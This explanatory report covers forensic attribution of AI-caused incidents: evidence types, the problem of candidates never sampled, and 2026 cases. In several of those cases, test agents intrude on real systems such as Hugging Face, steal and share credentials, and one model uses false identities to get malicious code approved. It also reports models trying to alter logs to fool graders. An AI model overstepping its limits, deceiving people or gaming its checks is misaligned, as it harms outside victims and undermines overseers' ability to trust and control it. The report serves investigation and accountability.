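# Attributing an AI-caused incident to a system when the candidates are unknown

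## What can be attributed, and from what evidence?

AI attribution means identifying which AI system produced a piece of content or took an action. It matters most after harm, such as a defamatory article, a cloned voice on the phone, or an intrusion into a company's servers. The investigator suspects an AI system, has some trace of what it did, and can collect samples from the systems that are easy to access, but nobody has a complete list of the systems that could have done it. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) puts the number of distinct checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) on public sharing platforms in the hundreds of thousands, with new ones added every day. Developers also run models they have never released.

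### Levels of attribution

An answer to "which system did it?" can stop at any of several levels:

- the *model family*: models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the successive versions of GPT or Claude and their fine-tunes;
- the *exact version*: Claude Opus 4.5, say, as opposed to Claude Opus 5;
- the *fine-tune*: a copy of some version that somebody, often not its developer, has trained further;
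- the *harness*: the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions;
- the *deployment*: one running installation, with its own model, harness, stored memory and credentials;
- the *operator*: the person or organisation that set the deployment going and holds its accounts.

Suppose four hundred tenants in one town get emails demanding rent they do not owe. The phrasing fits one model family far better than any other the investigator has sampled, but it does not identify the version. If anyone can download a model from that family, the emails could also have come from a stranger's fine-tune. The email provider then hands over its sign-in log, which leads to a small lettings agency. The investigator now knows the operator, from evidence unrelated to the model, but not who is to blame. The agency may have told its agent to chase everybody on a list, the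 firm that sold the agent may have shipped a faulty payments tool, or an outsider may have hidden instructions in a spreadsheet that the agent read. Knowing the model family does not help the investigator choose among these explanations.

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) treats identifying the source model as a step towards finding the people who are accountable. The law gives little help in getting from the model to those people because, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents.

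Even attribution to a model family, the coarsest level, can become less accurate as new versions are released. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built a system that assigns a text to one of five families and trained it on text from the oldest of four versions in each. It named the right family for 99.7% of new texts from those same versions. Accuracy fell to 84.3% on later versions, and to 74.3% when the subject matter and prompting style changed as well. The true family was always among the five, so an investigator who doesn't know the candidates faces a harder problem.

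Attributing an output to an exact model is harder still. *DNA* (2026), a method for attributing generated images, first picks a model family or answers "unknown". If it picks a family, it then picks the exact model from a fixed list, with no "unknown" option. If the first stage assigns an image from a new fine-tune to a family, the second stage will therefore name a different model from that family.

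An agent's trace reflects both the model and its harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, offers it tools, enforces permissions and controls when the work stops. According to *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), the harness affects both what an investigator sees and what the model does. This also makes the harness itself identifiable. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ran three open-source web agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and recorded their encrypted connections, web requests and browser behaviour, so any differences came from the agent software. It could not separate the model from the software in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents, so a match to one of those identifies only the combination.

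Attributing an incident to the wrong level can lead an operator to repair the wrong part of the system. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment in the model. An operator who concludes that the model is misaligned may retrain it and leave the poisoned memory in place.

### Four kinds of evidence

*Linkage evidence* is a specific item, such as a credential, an account or a log entry, that ties an incident to one operator's systems. The sign-in log in the rent case is an example. When the agent runs on a model that a vendor hosts, the vendor usually has the best linkage evidence, but it must have kept its logs and be willing to search them. An operator who runs a model on private hardware leaves no vendor log. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the harmful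 actions and the network traffic, while the vendor sees the calls to its model and the account that made them. Neither can connect the two sets of evidence alone. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the source became clear only when Hugging Face and OpenAI combined the findings of their investigations.

Better identifiers would make linkage easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes unique, verifiable identifiers for agents. Under this proposal, model developers would supply provenance for the model and signal changes such as fine-tuning, agent developers would build the systems that issue credentials, and deployers would keep those credentials current. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged such schemes too new to know whether they would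 work at scale.

*Deliberate marks* are signals that a developer adds to outputs on purpose. The best known is the watermark, which *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes from a fingerprint, which comes from the model's own characteristics. A mark therefore requires work by the developer in advance, and reading it usually requires the developer's detector or key. European law now requires much of this work. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission's page on it says that marking is mandatory from 2 August 2026, or from 2 December for systems already on the market.

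The code requires signatories to mark content as AI-generated, but not to identify the system that produced it, which an investigator needs to know. It encourages them to add the names of the system and the company, and lets them decide whether to include the model's version or log outputs. Each signatory must also provide a detector for its own marks, free of charge to law enforcement, so a positive result will often point to a provider even if the mark contains no name.

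Anthropic's text watermark shows what such a result can establish. When several next words would do equally well, a secret key and the preceding words determine which is used, and whoever holds the key can test whether a passage fits the pattern. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) states that a positive test means only that Claude was probably involved, perhaps as an editor. The test does not identify the user, organisation or chat, and the key cannot be used to recognise another company's AI. The signal is weak in short passages and in code, where few words are free to vary. This limits its use after an intrusion, because the traces are largely commands and code. A negative test proves very little. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, translation, older models and, for some models, unusual sampling settings among the reasons Claude's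 text may carry no detectable mark.

A third kind of evidence is *the system's own statement of its identity*. Getting this statement needs no help from the developer at the time, but the answer depends on how the developer trained the model to respond. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact model. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, got much worse results when they asked indirectly, burying the question in a story, an unrelated task or an image. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model flatly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The rate can differ sharply from one version to the next, as it did between Kimi-K2.5 (61%) and Kimi-K2.6 (11%).

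The label on a service is also the seller's claim about which model it runs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits resold access points to check whether they serve the advertised models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, cites recent audits in which a substantial fraction of commercial endpoints deviated from the vendor's reference model.

The last kind is the *behavioural fingerprint*, a statistical pattern in outputs or actions that tends to distinguish one system from others. The pattern can be in word choice, in faint regularities in an image's pixels or, for agents, in their actions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models and harnesses behind attacks, cites work that distinguished 14 models using the actions and timings that a website records. Much of the research concerns fingerprinting because it requires only samples, not the developer's cooperation.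 But an investigator cannot sample a model that its developer has kept private. Fingerprints can also pass from one model to another. Ko and colleagues applied their system to models trained on another model's outputs, a practice known as distillation, and it identified the correct teacher every time. This is useful for detecting distillation, but it complicates attribution because a student's output may carry its teacher's fingerprint.

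### How access changes the inquiry

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, organise an investigation around what the investigator can access. *White-box* access covers the model's internals, including its weights, its training data and the process that produced it. *Grey-box* access covers the deployment's logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool calls, but not the model's internals. *Black-box* access covers inputs, outputs, timing and other externally visible behaviour. Their process model describes what is feasible with each type of access in four phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting.

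In one invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm, with grey-box access, shows that the suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has only transcripts and reported version numbers, and the provider has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. The regulator can demonstrate a pattern of harm but cannot tell whether the fault was in the model or in the documents it was given.

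Outside investigators also face the problem that some evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers of evidence by how fast they vanish, from the memory of the processor running the model and the exact text in the model's context to the weights and training data. The short-lived layers survive only if someone was already recording them, and the provider holds most of the durable ones. To partly address this, they call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the version, configuration and context that produced it. They describe their workflow as a starting point that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

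All three parties in that case know which assistant misbehaved. An investigator who does not know the source starts in a black-box position, with no provider to ask for disclosure.

### Passive traces and live questioning

Most investigations begin with *passive* evidence, which is what the system left behind in response to inputs the investigator did not choose. If the system is still running, the investigator can also question it *actively* by choosing inputs and observing the responses. Bruckner asked 165 models for single-token answers (a token is a word or part of one) and compared how often each model gave each answer. This identified a model's family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The same data worked better for checking a claimed identity. When Bruckner set the test to wrongly accept and wrongly reject claims at the same rate, that rate was below 11% with about a hundred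 short queries.

Investigators can rarely question an attacker's agent directly, but they can plant material for it to read. *Say Shibboleth* uses decoy services whose requirements draw out evidence about the attacking model, along with probes that identify its harness. Chocron and colleagues instead plant signals to trace the agent to an account. An authorised body puts a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference code, where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks vendors to search their logs for that string in a narrow window. A match identifies the session and the account. If the operator rewrites incoming text to strip such strings, the planted signal is a combination of ordinary features that the agent needs for its task, such as a topic and a tone. This linkage evidence can identify the operator's account without any fingerprint of the model, but it requires a vendor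 to cooperate and investigators to predict correctly where the agent will look next.

### Closed and open sets

Fingerprint methods work by comparison, so the result depends on which samples the investigator has. In the examples below, the investigator of the rent emails has samples from models A, B and C.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | The systems for which the investigator holds samples or a trained profile | A, B and C |
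| In-set source | A true source that is in the reference set | B wrote the emails |
| Out-of-set source | A true source that is not in the reference set | D, which nobody has sampled, wrote them |
| Closed-set attribution | Choosing the best match on the assumption that the source is in the reference set | The only possible answers are A, B and C, even if D wrote the emails |
| Open-set attribution | Choosing a match or answering that the source is none of the known systems | The answer may be A, B, C or "none of these" |
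| Rejection | The answer "none of these", given when the match falls below a threshold | C matches best, at 0.41, but the threshold is 0.60 |
| False acceptance | Naming a known system when the source is out of set | D wrote the emails and the answer is "C" |
| AUROC | The chance that a random known-source sample scores as more familiar than a random unknown-source one; 0.5 is guessing | At 0.90, an email from A, B or C outscores one from an outside system in nine random pairs out of ten |

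*Face-trace* (2026), on synthetic faces, gives the open-set rule in symbols. Let f(x) be the best match for a sample x, s(x) a score for how unfamiliar the sample looks, and τ the threshold. The answer is f(x) if s(x) ≤ τ, and "none of these" if s(x) > τ. A low τ prevents false acceptances but also rejects samples from known systems. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, therefore counts "none of these" as a correct rejection when the generator is new and as a missed attribution when it is known.

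AUROC measures how well the scores rank samples across all thresholds, but an investigator has to use a single threshold. AUROC also does not depend on how often the true source is outside the candidate set, so even a value of 0.90 does not give the probability that a particular named system is the wrong one.

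## How were the AI systems behind real incidents identified?

In the 2026 incidents described below, the organisation that had been running or testing the AI system identified it. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the clearest example, because Hugging Face published what it believed before anyone knew which system was responsible.

### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company had run AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, apparently on a harness made for security research. It did not know which model the system used, but suggested either a jailbroken hosted model (one manipulated into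 ignoring its safety rules) or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone could have downloaded.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the incident. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model that OpenAI sells and that nobody had jailbroken. The other was a more capable, unreleased model, which OpenAI described a week later as a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI had been running both through ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off.

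Hugging Face had identified the harness more accurately than the model, since the agents were in fact working on a security exercise. After the announcement, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. The suspicion was correct, but Hugging Face could not have identified which lab it was from the agent's sophistication alone.

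### How the two companies found the match

OpenAI later set out its side of the investigation in a technical report. The main steps were these:

- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: At 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face.
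- 20 July: Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform, which the report calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. It had also come across the same Organization 1 account, and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server.
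- 21 July: OpenAI made its announcement.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the same ending from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that it had already done so, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

The hostname was the most specific of the three matching items because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research. Ten days earlier, an agent had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, so a second attacker could in principle have held some of the same ones. OpenAI's report therefore treats the overlap in credentials as making a common incident possible but not certain. The password for the Organization 1 account had also leaked, in a public archive of pasted text. For all three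 matches to be a coincidence, another attacker would have had to find the same leaked credentials, use the same leaked storage account and leave the name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's records, all in the same few days.

All of this is linkage evidence. OpenAI's account of the match doesn't describe anyone comparing the attacker's behaviour with samples from known models.

The match also depended on luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the 19 July alert. That activity was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days earlier, and without it there would have been no alert that day. Chocron and colleagues' point that victims and vendors each hold half the evidence applies closely here. From 13 to 19 July, Hugging Face could not trace the attack in its records, and OpenAI did not know about the attack even though it had records of it.

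OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the server from which test agents downloaded software packages. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

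### Did the FBI alert OpenAI?

The published evidence does not support one account, in which OpenAI learned what had happened from an FBI phone call on 18 or 19 July.

The claim seems to have grown out of a Reuters report carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch. This describes the victim contacting the FBI, not the FBI contacting OpenAI. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation, or why OpenAI's staff had examined their logs that weekend, so readers were left to guess what prompted the check.

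Later summaries changed the wording. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) kept to the order of events, saying that OpenAI noticed after somebody had notified the FBI. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, wrote that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement", which is easy to read as meaning that the FBI's involvement led to the discovery.

OpenAI's technical report gives a different trigger, the monitoring alert of 19 July, and its account of the response doesn't mention a call from the FBI. The omission is not conclusive, since a company might prefer to leave out such a call. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI told Reuters that the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. But none of these reports quotes anyone who describes a call. Two of Reuters' sources said instead that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible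 only after Hugging Face published its disclosure.

In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's reply to connect it to the intrusion.

### Nobody outside OpenAI could have sampled the main model

On 16 July, Hugging Face could not have named the main source even with an excellent fingerprinting method and samples from every model on the market. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, so no outsider could have had reference samples from it, and the source was out of set for everyone except OpenAI.

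OpenAI stopped all use of the model on 25 July, and says it has encrypted the model and restricted research access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of outside reviewers who worked at OpenAI's offices, but even they could not query the model. An outside researcher therefore cannot now profile the model and check whether a fingerprint would have matched Hugging Face's log.

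GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available, so an investigator could have sampled it. But METR estimates that it powered only about 5% of the attacking agents, while the research model powered about 95%. A match to GPT-5.6 Sol would also have made one of OpenAI's customers the natural suspect, as in Hugging Face's theory of a jailbroken hosted model, because anybody with an account can use a commercial model.

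Samples of the commercial product might not have matched the attack in any case. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol with filters, instructions and a harness that the test version lacked. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions. An investigator who compared the attack with the product's usual behavior could therefore have ruled out the right model. Other traits, such as the model's phrasing or the way it writes commands, may change much less, but OpenAI's experiment did not measure them.

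### Dividing the actions between two models

The match on 20 July identified the operator but did not show which model had done what, and the credentials could not establish that either.

OpenAI designed many of its research workloads to log in to the package server with one shared credential. A log entry under that credential shows that a research agent accessed the server, but not which agent or model it was. OpenAI withdrew the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Two days later, according to Willison's timeline, agents found a way to leave messages on the server without logging in.

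Stolen credentials were also unreliable identifiers. When agents found Hugging Face credentials, they posted them on an improvised message board, where agents in other test runs picked them up. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Tracing that credential to its theft could have led an investigator to a different agent, running on a different model.

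To divide the actions, OpenAI went back to its records of the test runs. It attributes the principal chain of the intrusion to the research model, including reading files on Hugging Face's production machines, retrieving private data, setting up command channels and reaching private code repositories. Its list for GPT-5.6 Sol is shorter:

- one agent checked that leaked Hugging Face credentials worked and created a repository;
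- another reproduced an attack that other agents had already developed, and ran code on a different production machine;
- two more read small amounts of protected data;
- others took part in the message board.

The published accounts do not fully show which model did what. OpenAI says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines but does not give a figure for each model, and it attributes several steps only to "an agent". METR found that the two models accounted for all or nearly all of the attacking agents, but could not rule out a small contribution from others.

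The division also depends on OpenAI's records being intact. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to fool the automated grader. It reports that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of an agent's actions changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

Without such records, an artefact can point to the wrong system. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator who recognised these artefacts could reasonably have made the mistake of attributing the access to the earlier model.

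### Other incidents disclosed in 2026

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme in June and read public and non-public files. The Australian government revealed the breach in September. Officials were furious that OpenAI had taken months to disclose it, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems.

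Attribution was easier for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, because it was running the agents itself. According to OpenAI's (2026) post on tests by outside organisations, AISI started a cybersecurity test with internet access on 25 July. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August. AISI identified 19 events, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models.

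ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) names the other lab as Anthropic. In one event, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false identities to try to get developers to approve malicious code for an open-source project. People spotted the effort, and the model tried to continue under a new identity. Spotting a false identity does not identify the model behind it, and the institute was the one that named Mythos 5.

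In another case of credentials passing between agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that the other lab's agent had left in public view. An outsider who traced the token could have attributed one lab's model's actions to the other's. But the institute knew which model it had started in each run.

OpenAI's post also describes an incident involving Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July.

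At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. According to ABC News, the models had hacked into outside organisations during tests, and the target did not notice in any of the three cases.

While reviewing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that its models had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the remaining two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used leaked credentials to create a repository and a web relay on Hugging Face's own platform, an episode OpenAI disclosed three months later in its technical report.

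| Incident | Who noticed | Who named the system | Evidence | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, after comparing findings with Hugging Face | Credentials, a storage account and a hostname | 9 days from the first break-in to the match; 10 to the announcement | OpenAI |
| Four accounts on other services, July | OpenAI, during its review of the intrusion | OpenAI | OpenAI's review of its models' activity | Up to 19 days from first use to publication | OpenAI |
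| Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, which told the government | OpenAI | OpenAI's disclosure | About three months | Kobie |
| UK AISI tests, from 25 July | The institute, from unusual data transfers | The institute | It was running the agents | 3 days to notice; 9 to tell OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Irregular's tests | Irregular | Irregular | It was running the agents | Date of the break-in not given; Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI |
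| Anthropic's three test break-ins | None of the targets | Anthropic | Anthropic's disclosure | Not given | ABC News |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion it suffered on its own, but it still needed the operator's help to identify the system.

### The cases that nobody claimed

An incident appears in this table only if somebody notices it, somebody with the right records connects it to a system, and that party decides to publish. Many incidents could fail at one of these steps. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so without Anthropic's disclosure there would have been no publicly known incident to attribute. Hugging Face noticed its intrusion but could not connect it to a system. If OpenAI's alert had not sounded, the public record might still consist of the 16 July disclosure and its two wrong guesses. The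 Medicare case remained unpublished for about three months.

Whether a case is disclosed depends partly on who ran the model. A developer that tests its own models has detailed logs, and public pressure or the prospect of discovery may push it to admit responsibility. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has strong reasons to stay silent and leaves no vendor log. Disclosed cases will therefore overrepresent developers' tests relative to attacks by people who were hiding.

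The distortion can be large. Let p be the true share of incidents that come from developers' tests, a the chance that such an incident is publicly traced to its system, and b the same chance for all other incidents. The share of developers' tests among the disclosed cases is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose developers' tests caused 20 of 100 hypothetical incidents. If developers disclose half of those 20, and only one of the other 80 ever becomes public, the record contains 11 incidents. Developers' tests then account for 91% of the recorded incidents, though they caused only 20% of all 100.

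The table contains only solved cases, so any attribution success rate calculated from it would be 100%, whatever investigators' real record was. It is also a poor basis for estimating π, the proportion of cases in which the true source is in the reference set, which is a problem for the later section on expected error. The table does show that a model no outsider could sample has caused at least one real intrusion, so a reference set of every public model can still be incomplete.

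The recorded delays are also biased toward short ones, because an incident from June 2026 that takes a year to trace cannot appear in a table compiled that December. The three months in the Medicare case is the longest delay among traced incidents, but the delays for untraced incidents are still growing.

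## Why is a known system named when the true source is unknown?

Nobody outside OpenAI had samples of the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. If Hugging Face had run the attack log through a closed-set classifier, the classifier would still have named a model, perhaps with a confidence figure like 99%. Such a figure is calculated using only the systems that the investigator has sampled.

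### How scores become probabilities

A closed-set classifier first scores how well each candidate explains the sample. For text, a common score is the *log-likelihood*: the logarithm of the probability that the candidate's profile assigns to exactly that sequence of words. These scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a better fit. The classifier then raises e to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each value by their total. For a candidate k with score s_k, the probability is

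P(k) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)],

where K is the number of candidates. Engineers call this formula softmax. When the scores are log-likelihoods, it is Bayes' theorem with equal starting odds for every candidate.

The probabilities are split among only the candidates, so they always add up to one. With three candidates, the best match must get at least a third, even if none of them produced the text.

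Suppose the investigator of the rent emails scores a text of 200 tokens against models A, B and C:

| Candidate | Log-likelihood | Gap from the best | exp(gap) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −410 | 0 | 1 | 99.3% |
| B | −415 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.67% |
| C | −420 | −10 | 0.000045 | 0.0045% |

A gets 99.3% because a gap of 5 makes the text about 148 times more probable under A's profile than under B's. But texts of this length that A wrote usually score near −300. A's profile typically gives the tokens of A's own writing a geometric average probability of about 22%, but it gives the tokens of this text about 13%. So A fits the text badly, even though it fits far better than B or C. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −300, −305 and −310 would produce the same 99.3%.

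Suppose that D wrote the text, and that the investigator later obtains samples from D and finds that the text scores −305 under D's profile. D's probability is then almost 100%, and A's falls below one in 10⁴⁵, although A's score has not changed. The original 99.3% was the probability of A *given that the author is A, B or C*. The probability that A wrote the text is 99.3% multiplied by the probability that the author is one of those three. If the investigator sees the poor fit and puts that second probability at 10%, A's probability is 9.9%.

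Collecting more text can make the problem worse. With ten times as much text and the same average gap per token, A's log-likelihood would be 50 higher than B's, and the combined probability of B and C would be about 2 in 10²², even though D wrote every word.

A poor absolute fit suggests that the source is out of set but doesn't prove it. System A might also score −410 on its own text if the operator had asked for something odd, such as rent demands in rhyme. The investigator therefore needs a threshold for deciding when a fit is too poor.

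Working attribution systems often discard the absolute fit too. Ko and colleagues' text classifier computes likelihoods, but its attribution score uses only the token-by-token differences between candidates, and a score made only of differences cannot show that every candidate fits badly. The score also caps how much any one token can count, which in one comparison raised accuracy on later model versions from 78.24% to 82.79%.

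Livne and colleagues' image classifier computes scores rather than likelihoods. It scores each 64-by-64-pixel patch against every known generator, averages each generator's scores across the patches and picks the generator with the highest average. Training pushes the right generator's score above the others, and adding the same amount to every score would not change the training objective. That objective does not define what a high or low score should mean for an image from an unfamiliar generator.

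### Which candidate gets the blame

A closed-set classifier gives an out-of-set source to whichever candidate it most resembles, so the likely mistake depends on why the source is missing.

A *fine-tune* usually resembles the model it came from. Livne and colleagues trained their classifier on 17 image generators and tested whether it could reject ten others. It did worst on fine-tunes from known families, which it confidently assigned to a known model in the same family. Text models in the same family can also resemble each other. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* found that the 13-billion-parameter and 65-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA have similar fingerprints. An investigator who names only the family will therefore often be right, but if they name the exact model, its developer may have to answer for changes that someone else made.

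If the true source is a *new version* and the reference set lists exact versions, the classifier has to name an older version or a rival system. If the set lists only families, the classifier can name the right family but may still choose the wrong one. When Ko and colleagues tested their system on later versions with no option to reject, it assigned 15.7% of the texts to a rival company's family.

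A *student model* can carry its teacher's fingerprint into another developer's product. Ko and colleagues tested six public students, two each for GPT, Claude and Gemini, and their system attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to the teacher's family. It traced both GPT students to GPT even though one developer had started from Qwen3-8B and the other from Llama-3.1-8B. These attributions are all wrong for an investigator who wants to know which system sent a message.

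An unreleased model may look like its developer's products if the investigator has sampled them and the developer has not changed too much since building them. Otherwise, the investigator will match it to a competitor's model. The investigator cannot check which has happened until the developer releases the model or admits to running it.

A known model in an unfamiliar harness can also be out of set in practice, because an agent's profile describes the model and harness together. Suppose the investigator has profiled Claude in one harness and GPT in another, and an attacker runs GPT in the harness used for Claude. The reference set includes GPT but not this combination, so a classifier that relies on the order of tool calls will name Claude.

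*Several models acting together* may produce text that resembles the output of a model that took no part. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes a router that can put several models behind one model name, for example by running them in parallel, giving them separate roles or calling extra models only for hard requests. Suppose model A uses 2 dashes per thousand words, B uses 10 and C uses 6. If A and B each write half of a document, it will contain about 6 dashes per thousand words, and a classifier that relies on dashes will attribute it to C.

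Finally, the source may be *a human or ordinary software*. A lettings agent with a mail-merge template could have sent the rent emails, and a classifier with only AI models in its reference set would still attribute them to one of those models. Ko and colleagues treat the question of whether a machine wrote a text as a separate task, and an investigator who skips it is assuming that a machine did. Similarly, in an intrusion, a conventional scanning script can send requests as fast and as regularly as an AI agent.

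### DeepSeek-R1 and the OpenAI match

Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, encountered the forced-choice problem in early 2025. Its paper *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) describes three classifiers with different architectures, trained to assign English texts to four families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. The system gave an answer only when all three agreed. On 200,000 new texts from the four families, the classifiers disagreed on 1.06%, and 99.88% of the unanimous answers were correct.

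The researchers then gave the same 13,000 prompts to four models from outside those families:

| Model | No agreement | Unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 100% | None |
| phi-4 | 99.3% | 0.7%, all families together |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 26% OpenAI, 8.8% Llama |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.7% | 74.2% OpenAI |

The three classifiers were expected to disagree about unfamiliar models because each would make different mistakes. They did disagree about Grok-1 and phi-4, but all three made the same mistake on roughly 9,600 texts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Requiring unanimity protects against independent errors, because if each classifier errs independently at a rate p, all three err together at a rate of p³. It gives much less protection when the text resembles one of the candidates, since the classifiers can all respond to the same resemblance.

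The resemblance to OpenAI's models is therefore real, at least in the features these classifiers use. Three classifiers choosing at random among four families would agree on one text in 16, or about 6%, and on OpenAI in only one text in 64. The prompts can't explain the result by themselves, because all four models received the same ones. The Grok-1 result also looks less impressive when compared with chance. Agreement on none of 13,000 texts is well below the random rate, which suggests that the classifiers consistently tended toward different wrong answers. That disagreement happened to produce the right outcome, but nobody designed it to recognise a new model.

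Much of the public interest was in whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. Bitton and colleagues wrote of "strong stylistic similarity" and said that it raised questions about the cause, but they did not examine which features of the writing produced the match. Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek AI a brand new secondhand ChatGPT* went further, reporting that the classifiers "unanimously voted that DeepSeek's outputs were generated using OpenAI's models" and that the signs suggested DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's copyrighted content. The classifiers had voted on which of four families each text most resembled, and they disagreed on a quarter of the texts.

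Training on OpenAI's outputs is one of several possible explanations for the match. Text from ChatGPT is all over the web, so a developer can train on it without ever querying OpenAI's models. Two developers may also have used similar web data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that training datasets have fingerprints that carry through to models trained on them. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, answered that it was called ChatGPT, and that its responses and GPT-4o's were harder to classify than those of other models. A model trained on ChatGPT conversations might well give that answer, but the answer doesn't show how DeepSeek got any such conversations.

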